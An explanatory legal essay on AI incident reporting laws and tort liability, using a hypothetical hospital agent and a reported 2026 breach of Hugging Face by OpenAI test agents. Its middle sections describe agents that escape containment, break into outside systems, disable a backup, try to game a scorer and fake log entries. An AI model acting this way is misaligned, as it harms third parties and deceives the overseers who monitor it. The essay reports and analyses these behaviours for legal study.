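# Can AI Incident Reporting Duties Replace Liability Rules or Prepare for Them?

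## What liability rules and reporting duties each do

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. Liability rules, an older and separate part of the law, determine who must pay for a harm and on what conditions. Lawmakers have so far found it easier to agree that companies must report than on who should pay, which raises the question of how far reporting duties can serve the purposes of liability rules.

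In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The software vendor that sells it built it on a frontier developer's model. The hospital sets the agent to merge duplicate patient files. Overnight, the agent overwrites the allergy and medication fields in several thousand records and switches off the backup job that kept interrupting its work. The hospital cancels a week of operations and pays specialists to rebuild the files. One patient receives an antibiotic she is allergic to and survives with a lasting injury.

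### Civil liability

Both the hospital and the patient would look first to tort law. A tort suit lets the victim of a wrong seek a remedy from the person who injured her (*Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). In the United States and other countries whose legal systems descend from England's, judges have made most of this law case by case. Continental European systems cover many of the same matters in civil codes.

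The usual ground for a claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists four elements the claimant must prove: duty, breach, causation and damages. Duty should be easy to prove here, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Breach means that the developer or the vendor fell short of that care, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing whether it would destroy data to finish a task. Causation covers whether the records would have survived if the company had taken care, and whether the loss is close enough to the failure for the law to connect them. According to UBC Wiki, some scholars would rather count these as separate elements. Damage is the patient's injury and the bill for the files. The injury is easier to establish, since a court might not treat corrupted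 data as damaged property.

Strict liability removes the element of breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that judges are reluctant to extend it to new activities. Product liability mixes strict and negligence-like standards, and it would apply to the developer only if a court classified the AI system as a product. The few courts that had faced this question by 2024 mostly thought that software was not a product unless it came inside a physical object.

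The choice between negligence and strict liability matters because courts consider rather narrow questions in negligence cases. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases to check whether the company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the patient would not need to show either that the company neglected those practices or that it should not have built the system.

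### What a claim achieves

A successful claim compensates the victim by moving the loss to the party that caused it. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, though how well it does this compared with regulation is a separate economic question. Weil thinks this pressure matters most for third parties. The patient, unlike the hospital, didn't choose the agent and can't put pressure on the vendor by switching to another.

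Lawsuits also reveal facts. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so the patient's lawyers could ask for the agent's logs and the developer's test results. If the court then rules, other developers can learn something from the judgment about what reasonable care requires. Providing information is probably the least dependable of liability's functions. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, and a case that does reach judgment can take years or even decades. Fear of a suit may also discourage a company from investigating or documenting its own risks, since the record could later help a claimant.

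### Duties to report, notify and consult

Procedural duties require a company or a state to communicate with someone. They do not require it to pay.

A reporting duty is owed to a public authority. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, justify compulsory reporting on the grounds that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose what went wrong. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, it must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. In the European Union, the developer reports to the AI Office, which is part of the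 European Commission.

California would probably require a report in the hospital's case only because the patient was harmed. Loss of control over a model is reportable there if it causes death or bodily injury, so several thousand corrupted records would not be enough on their own.

Once the report is filed, the office and the state's attorney general may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public receives an annual summary that combines all incidents. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. A private hospital is not among the named recipients, and it could not obtain the report through a public-records request, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum summary of the act. The hospital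 could file its own report through a channel that, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, is open to members of the public as well as developers.

A notification duty is owed to the people, firms or states that an incident affects or may affect. A notice can identify whose AI system was involved. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned whose agent it was five days later, when OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from an internal test. In the invented case, a useful notice to the hospital would include the version of the agent that ran, the fields it changed and when it changed them. The hospital could then restore the right files and warn the doctors who were relying on the wrong ones.

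A consultation duty requires a party to discuss a risk or an incident with those affected, but not to get their agreement. The vendor might have to meet the hospital before switching the agent back on. The hospital could ask what had changed and object, but the vendor could still go ahead.

| Job | Reporting duty | Notification duty | Consultation duty | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensate the victim | No | No | No | Yes, if the claim succeeds and the defendant can pay |
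| Give reasons to take care | Somewhat, through official scrutiny | Somewhat, through customers' reactions | Somewhat, through objections | Yes, through the prospect of damages |
| Bring facts to light | Yes, for the authority | Yes, for those affected | Partly, if the other side answers | Yes, for the parties, and for the public if there is a trial |
| Set a standard of care | No, though reports can inform one | No | No | Yes, if a court rules |
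| Warn others in time | Yes, if the authority passes the warning on | Yes | Yes, if it comes early | Rarely |

Reports are better than lawsuits at warning others. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents. These are events that could have caused harm but did not. If a nurse had spotted the wrong allergy field and the hospital had restored its files at no cost, nobody would have damage to sue over, but other hospitals would still want to know.

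Wei and Heim also give a reason to doubt that one reporting system can do everything listed in its column. In a review of nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, they found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer a report.

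### After a report and after a claim

If the developer files its report promptly and in full, the state receives a date and a brief description, but the hospital still has the same bill. The hospital also has no finding that anyone was at fault, and under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary instrument for complying with the AI Act, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The hospital may not have any more evidence than before, either. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the companies must keep.

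If the hospital instead sues for negligence and wins, it has a judgment for money, a finding that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the documents it obtained during the lawsuit. A settlement would also bring money, but usually without a public finding. In both cases, the hospital can collect only what the company can pay.

The hospital's contract might prevent it from getting that far. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The patient signed no such terms, so she could still sue the developer or the vendor, but she would have to show that something the company did caused her injury, which can be hard with AI systems. She could also sue the hospital for trusting the agent with her chart, and the hospital might have to compensate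 her even if it had signed away its own claim.

### What existing law already covers

The patient does not have to wait for an AI statute. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, frontier developers already have considerable exposure under ordinary tort law and may have to pay if they negligently develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage.

Governments are relying on older law too. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition law. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also seeks the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition and penalties of $2,500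 against each defendant per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit is evidence that a state's lawyers think existing law covers the testing of AI models, but no court has ruled on the claims, and a judge may disagree. Its main remedies would do little for a victim in the hospital's position, which would normally have to bring its own claim.

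How tort law applies to AI developers is much less certain. Defendants are generally not liable for unforeseeable injuries, and there is little case law on what a developer of general-purpose models should foresee. Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that developers are still responsible for known kinds of failure even if they cannot predict every output. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, published by The Brighter Side of News, summarises his proposal. Courts would also have to decide what precautions count as reasonable care, and when a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model. Each American state has its own tort law, so van der Merwe and colleagues think the answers could differ from state to state, as they have for gun manufacturers after mass shootings.

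Experts also disagree about whether legislatures should step in. Weil helped to design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which would fill what he sees as a gap. An injured outsider would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done the same thing, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, without her having to identify a precaution it failed to take. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. For these, if a court would infer a mental state from a human's behaviour, it would infer the same about the AI system unless the other side disproved it, which is called a rebuttable presumption. For the injured patient, the bill would shift the argument from the developer's testing to what the agent did and what the hospital and vendor could have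 expected.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It could expose both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar whom Weil is answering, thinks it is premature to rely on tort law while norms around AI are still forming, and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently. Van der Merwe and colleagues partly share his concern about expertise, but they still see tort law as a useful complement to regulation and a stopgap until regulation arrives.

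### Replace, prepare or delay

One of three competing claims about procedural duties and liability is that the duties can replace it. On this view, if reports allow companies and authorities to stop harm early enough, few losses will be left to dispute. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* comes close to this view when it describes SB 53 as preventive rather than punitive, a law that "deprioritizes liability" in favour of transparency and reporting. But it is comparing SB 53 with the heavier penalties in New York's bill. Such penalties go to the state, so they would not pay to rebuild the hospital's files.

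A more modest claim is that incident reports would supply the evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as an answer to the dilemma that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy similarly. But a law that gives legislators useful evidence could still give a claimant nothing she can use in court, because she needs something more specific, such as the logs from one night in one hospital.

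The third claim is that procedural duties delay the decision about who pays. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, a bill to make companies liable if their models caused serious harm. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, from the United States Studies Centre, recounts that technology companies fought the bill and Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a reporting law, followed a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that safety and liability provisions were traded away in SB 53 after the industry lobbied against them. This sequence fits the claim but does not prove it, because liability had already failed once before the reporting law existed and might have kept failing without it.

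All three claims can be partly true, even of the same incident. A report about the hospital's agent might lead other hospitals to switch theirs off, which no lawsuit would have achieved in time. Two years later, the patient might win or lose the case because of logs the developer saved while writing the report. But legislators who had just passed a reporting law might feel less pressure to settle who pays, and the hospital would keep bearing the cost.

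## Why it is hard to say who caused a frontier AI harm

A frontier AI system usually reaches the person it harms through several companies. The developer trains the model. An evaluator, either the developer or an outside firm, tests what the model can do. A cloud host rents out the computers the model runs on. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it in its own business, and a user gives it a task. In the hospital's case, the vendor and the hospital were both deployers, and the employee who set the agent to merge files was the user. Each of these parties holds only part of the record and can blame another.

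To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to identify the system that acted, explain what made it act that way and show that someone failed to take care. It would also have to prove its loss and answer any argument that another person's act broke the chain of causation.

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a useful test of these steps because it lacked much of the usual confusion. OpenAI was the developer, the evaluator and the user. It admitted that its models were responsible, and it let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

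### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards. The company wanted to measure their full ability.

According to a technical report by OpenAI, on 8 July agents that should have had no internet access gained it through a program OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link the breach to its agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

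Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

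### Which system acted

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could work out from the log what the agents had done, but not whose model they ran on. It could not even tell whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, which anyone can download.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Three days later, OpenAI staff investigating an alert about agents inside the company's systems found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies confirmed the link by comparing their records.

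Most victims could not count on that kind of help. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from other models. This would hardly matter to Hugging Face, since OpenAI was running all of the tests, but it could matter a great deal to the hospital. If the vendor had modified the developer's model, the developer would want to know whether the original would have done the same.

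### What made it act that way

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to three conditions that coincided: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The evidence for the first is strong. Of the 898 tasks, there are 198 that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reviewed the models' training and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this kind of behaviour increased over one of the training runs behind the research model.

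A harm can have several causes in law, so Hugging Face would not have to choose one. But the causes come from different people. ExploitGym's creators included impossible tasks by accident, while OpenAI trained the models and decided how long they could work. In the hospital's case, the developer trained the agent to persist, the vendor wrote its standing instructions, and the hospital chose the task. Each could say that the agent would have left the backup alone if not for something the others did.

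The two investigations also differ on the agents' goals. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly sought to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers used AI tools to sort 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment by motive. The tools classified around 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' attempts, but the researchers had no time to check the sorting closely. The attack was unnecessary, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

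The agents' exact motive probably matters less to a claimant than what they understood about the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If a human employee had written that before breaking into a company's servers, a court would treat it as evidence of intent. OpenAI itself did not intend the attack, and the law has no settled way to handle a case in which the company meant no harm but its program appeared to know it was breaking the rules.

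That problem also arises in criminal law. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But Robert Morris released his program on purpose, whereas OpenAI's agents got past controls meant to contain them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

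The agents' records are also less reliable than ordinary logs. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, so the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. All the fakes they found were small tests, though a more skilful one would have been harder to spot. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and that model had taken part in the attack.

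The researchers would have needed more access to explain why the models behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In this case, the researchers could not run the research model, and the terms of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

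### Whether someone failed to take care

Most of the evidence that OpenAI was careless comes from OpenAI itself. Its technical report shows that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", in the words of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package program until it stopped working, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the program offline and closed the route the agents had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day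 agents were reaching the internet again.

OpenAI can answer that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software made by another company, JFrog. It also describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. A court might accept that an event with no precedent was hard to foresee. But van der Merwe and colleagues had described something similar two years earlier. In their example, a company is testing a model's abilities when a computer worm written by the model escapes through a weakness in the containment, and the company may be liable for failing to guard against this.

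Hugging Face would also have to show that better care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has made that easier by stating that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert would have helped only if someone acted on it, and in June the staff on duty had let the test continue. In later experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses made them over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during the same tests. OpenAI presents this result as reassurance about its products, but a claimant could ask why the company didn't use similar instructions in its tests.

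No independent party has said whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. The seven questions that OpenAI and the outside researchers agreed on did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had test incidents. Some involved Irregular, an outside evaluator, and the explanation given for those was misconfiguration. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

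A misconfigured test is in one way an easier case for the victim, because courts are used to mistakes like a connection left open, and the victim would not have to argue about what an unprecedented group of agents might do. But an outside evaluator adds another possible defendant. The developer could say that the evaluator set up the test, and the evaluator could say that it followed the developer's specifications. Their contract may specify who had to check the network, but the victim is not a party to it and may not see it before suing.

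### Whether another person's act breaks the chain

A defendant can escape liability if someone else's later act was the real cause of the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts now tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that act. AI companies' warnings about the misuse of their models therefore help claimants, because a company would struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable after publishing a report on it. Some courts have still protected manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability for foreseeable misuse because they thought such liability would be bad for society or hard to administer.

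OpenAI's agents made their own choices in July, and no criminal misused the models. Because an AI agent is not a legal person, OpenAI would struggle to present those choices as someone else's wrongdoing.

Several other parties left openings. Hugging Face users had exposed their login credentials on the public internet, and both Hugging Face's dataset-processing system and JFrog's program had flaws. The agents also worked from a computing environment that a customer of the cloud host Modal had left open. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published an access point anyone on the internet could use without logging in, and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

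These weaknesses existed before the agents found them, so a court would probably see them as contributing to the loss rather than as later acts that broke the chain of causation. They could still affect who pays. In most American states, a claimant's own carelessness reduces what it can recover, so OpenAI could point to the flaws in Hugging Face's system. It could also try to make the Modal customer or JFrog pay part of the damages. Modal has the strongest defense, because it can say that the fault lay in what its customer built, not in what Modal rented out. In the hospital's case, the developer would ask why staff gave the agent permission to switch off backups.

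### What loss followed

The breach was a serious security failure, but the known damage to customers was small. Schneier reports that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, whose names suggest a connection to the tests the agents were trying to pass. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists to investigate.

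These are real costs, but negligence law mainly protects people and physical property. When someone copies a private code repository, the owner loses its secrecy but still has the code. A court might treat most of Hugging Face's loss as purely economic, and claimants often cannot recover that kind of loss for negligence. On the published record, this could be a bigger obstacle for Hugging Face than proving that OpenAI was careless. A claim for the hospital's cost of rebuilding its files has the same weakness.

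### Two proposals for changing the rules

Legal scholars have proposed two ways to make these steps easier for victims. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the main rule but changing what a victim must prove, using a malfunction doctrine borrowed from product liability. If a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or is clearly less safe than people can legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

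Without such a doctrine, a judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if the claimant has no evidence of carelessness. Under Ramakrishnan's rule, Hugging Face could rely on the break-in itself, which would plainly be a crime if a person had done it. Hugging Face would not need to know about the alert of 27 June. OpenAI could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover for economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing, which would help Hugging Face recover its losses. Because his rule is part of negligence law, it could apply to a model that a company only tests in-house, a situation that product liability does not fit well.

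The doctrine depends on inferring carelessness from bad behaviour, and that inference may be weaker for AI models than for ordinary products. A new kettle that explodes was probably defective. But OpenAI says that all current frontier language models sometimes cheat on their tasks. If even careful developers produce models that misbehave, misbehaviour alone is rather weak evidence of carelessness, and juries that infer carelessness from it might in effect impose something close to strict liability. The doctrine would also be harder to apply to the hospital. Overwriting records is not obviously like a crime, so the patient would have to argue about how safe people can expect a vendor-adapted agent to be.

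Weil would go further and impose liability regardless of whether the company took reasonable care. His article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would still have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its loss, but OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to an unknown flaw in JFrog's software. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design is similar but narrower.

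Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company cannot pay for a harm larger than everything it owns, so the prospect of ordinary damages gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Punitive damages could help because they go beyond the victim's loss. A court could use them in a small case to charge a company for the much larger disaster it had risked.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI development also benefits people who do not pay for it, and that negligence takes better account of those benefits. OpenAI's tests, for example, are meant to show what safeguards a model needs before the public can use it, so they partly benefit people outside the company. If OpenAI must pay for every harm from testing but cannot charge for all the benefits, it may test less. Weil's supporters could reply that Hugging Face did not agree to bear the cost of OpenAI's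 research, and that a company that finds a test worth running should be willing to pay for the damage. This reply seems strong if the test could have been run behind better barriers, but less convincing if no developer could have made it safer.

Ramakrishnan also accepts that under either proposal, including his own, fear of lawsuits would still discourage openness about risks. OpenAI published the dates on which its staff saw warnings and let the tests continue, but a company that expected those dates to lead to a lawsuit might have published less. He therefore thinks that no change to liability rules would be enough, and that governments also need to regulate developers before harm occurs.

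### Disputes of fact and disputes of rule

Some of these disagreements are about what happened, and better evidence can narrow them. Others are about who ought to bear a loss, and even a complete set of logs that everyone trusted would not settle them.

The alert of 27 June raises both factual and legal questions. Investigators can establish what the staff on duty saw, how long they looked at it and who else they told. If the staff made an honest but wrong judgement under pressure, lawyers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the mistake was negligent, or whether negligence should matter to Hugging Face's claim at all.

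The hospital's case would produce the same mixture at every step:

| Step | What logs and investigations could narrow | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted | Which version of the agent changed the records, and what the vendor had altered | Whether a developer should answer for a model that a vendor has modified |
| What made it act that way | Whether the agent would have switched off the backup under different instructions | How large a part a company's conduct must play before it has to pay |
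| Whether someone failed to take care | What tests the companies ran and what warnings they had | How much testing is enough, and whether a careful company should pay anyway |
| Whether another act breaks the chain | Whether hospital staff saw a warning and ignored it | Whether their mistake should excuse the developer |
| What loss followed | Which operations the hospital cancelled because of the corrupted files | Whether a company should pay for lost data and lost business |

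Facts can decide a case even when the legal rule is in dispute. If an investigation found that a developer had plainly ignored a danger, the claimant would probably win under either negligence or strict liability. The choice between the two rules matters most when the developer was careful, or when nobody can find out whether it was.

Investigators' access therefore affects how often courts have to face the harder question. OpenAI released far more than most claimants would see, whether or not a reporting law required it, but it also set limits. The outside researchers let it remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI's terms as too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators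 to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after sufficiently severe incidents.

Even compulsory investigations would leave gaps in the evidence, because AI agents can tamper with records and companies may not have kept the ones investigators need. Under ordinary negligence law, the claimant loses if the evidence is too weak to prove what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan's doctrine would shift part of that risk to the developer, as would a presumption of causation like the one in EU product liability law.

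## What AI developers must report, to whom and how fast

How much an authority learns about an incident depends on what triggers the duty to report, how soon the report is due, who receives it and what it must contain. Penalties and publicity affect how seriously companies take the duty. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same narrow trigger. The EU's trigger is broader. The US federal government has so far relied on warnings and voluntary guidance.

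### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or copying or changing them, that results in death or bodily injury
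- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model against its developer, to get around controls or monitoring, that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

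Three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, although a California State Assembly analysis describes the reporting system as a way to track severe or high-risk events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which compares SB 53 with the EU's rules, finds that deception is the only trigger in either law that clearly applies before harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident for developers only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The paper quotes a version of this category that also covers property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower provisions.

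The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office can be brief, as the hospital's case showed. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, so it could write on day 15 that it does not yet know the cause and never send anything else.

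The office must review every report from a developer, but SB 53 does not expressly give it power to demand logs or interview staff. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Legislators and the governor can see reports that the public cannot, but they may receive redacted versions that leave out what a company calls its trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

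### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's four categories and requires the same brief report. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

The reporting periods also start at different points. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company that has good reason to believe its model caused a death therefore cannot wait for its engineers to finish investigating. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when a suspicion became a discovery.

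Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can pass them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Only large developers face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The public cannot request the reports. The first annual summary is due in 2028.

New York may go further without a new statute. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the department can consider additional reporting or publication requirements when it writes its rules. Both states let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, if one is created. Developers using the federal route would still have to send New York a copy of each report. California's act has no such requirement, so a federal system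 could leave California with fewer reports than it gets now.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Its incident categories closely follow California's, judging by the summary in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the report has the same four items. Developers have 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, so the attorney general, who enforces the law, receives reports directly.

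The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. The core requirements for large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2029, according to a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft.

Illinois also requires independent audits, which California and New York do not. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain any failures. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit might reveal that a company failed to report an incident, but perhaps only months later, and auditors check compliance rather than investigate why a particular model went wrong.

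### The European Union

The EU has one reporting duty for models and another for the systems that companies build with them. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss, so serious injury to one patient qualifies, as does serious property damage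 far below $1 billion.

The Code of Practice specifies the deadlines. A developer that signs it promises to submit a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks and the theft of its weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

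These reports must contain much more than those in the American states. The developer must describe the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's own response, and analyse the root cause. It must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Developers may decline to sign the Code, but Article 55 still applies to them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

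Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices, and requires reports to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. If the hospital's agent counted as high-risk, the vendor that sold it could have to report, which no American state law would require.

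In July 2026, however, the EU postponed its high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Until the end of 2027, the EU will learn about serious incidents mainly from the companies that make the models.

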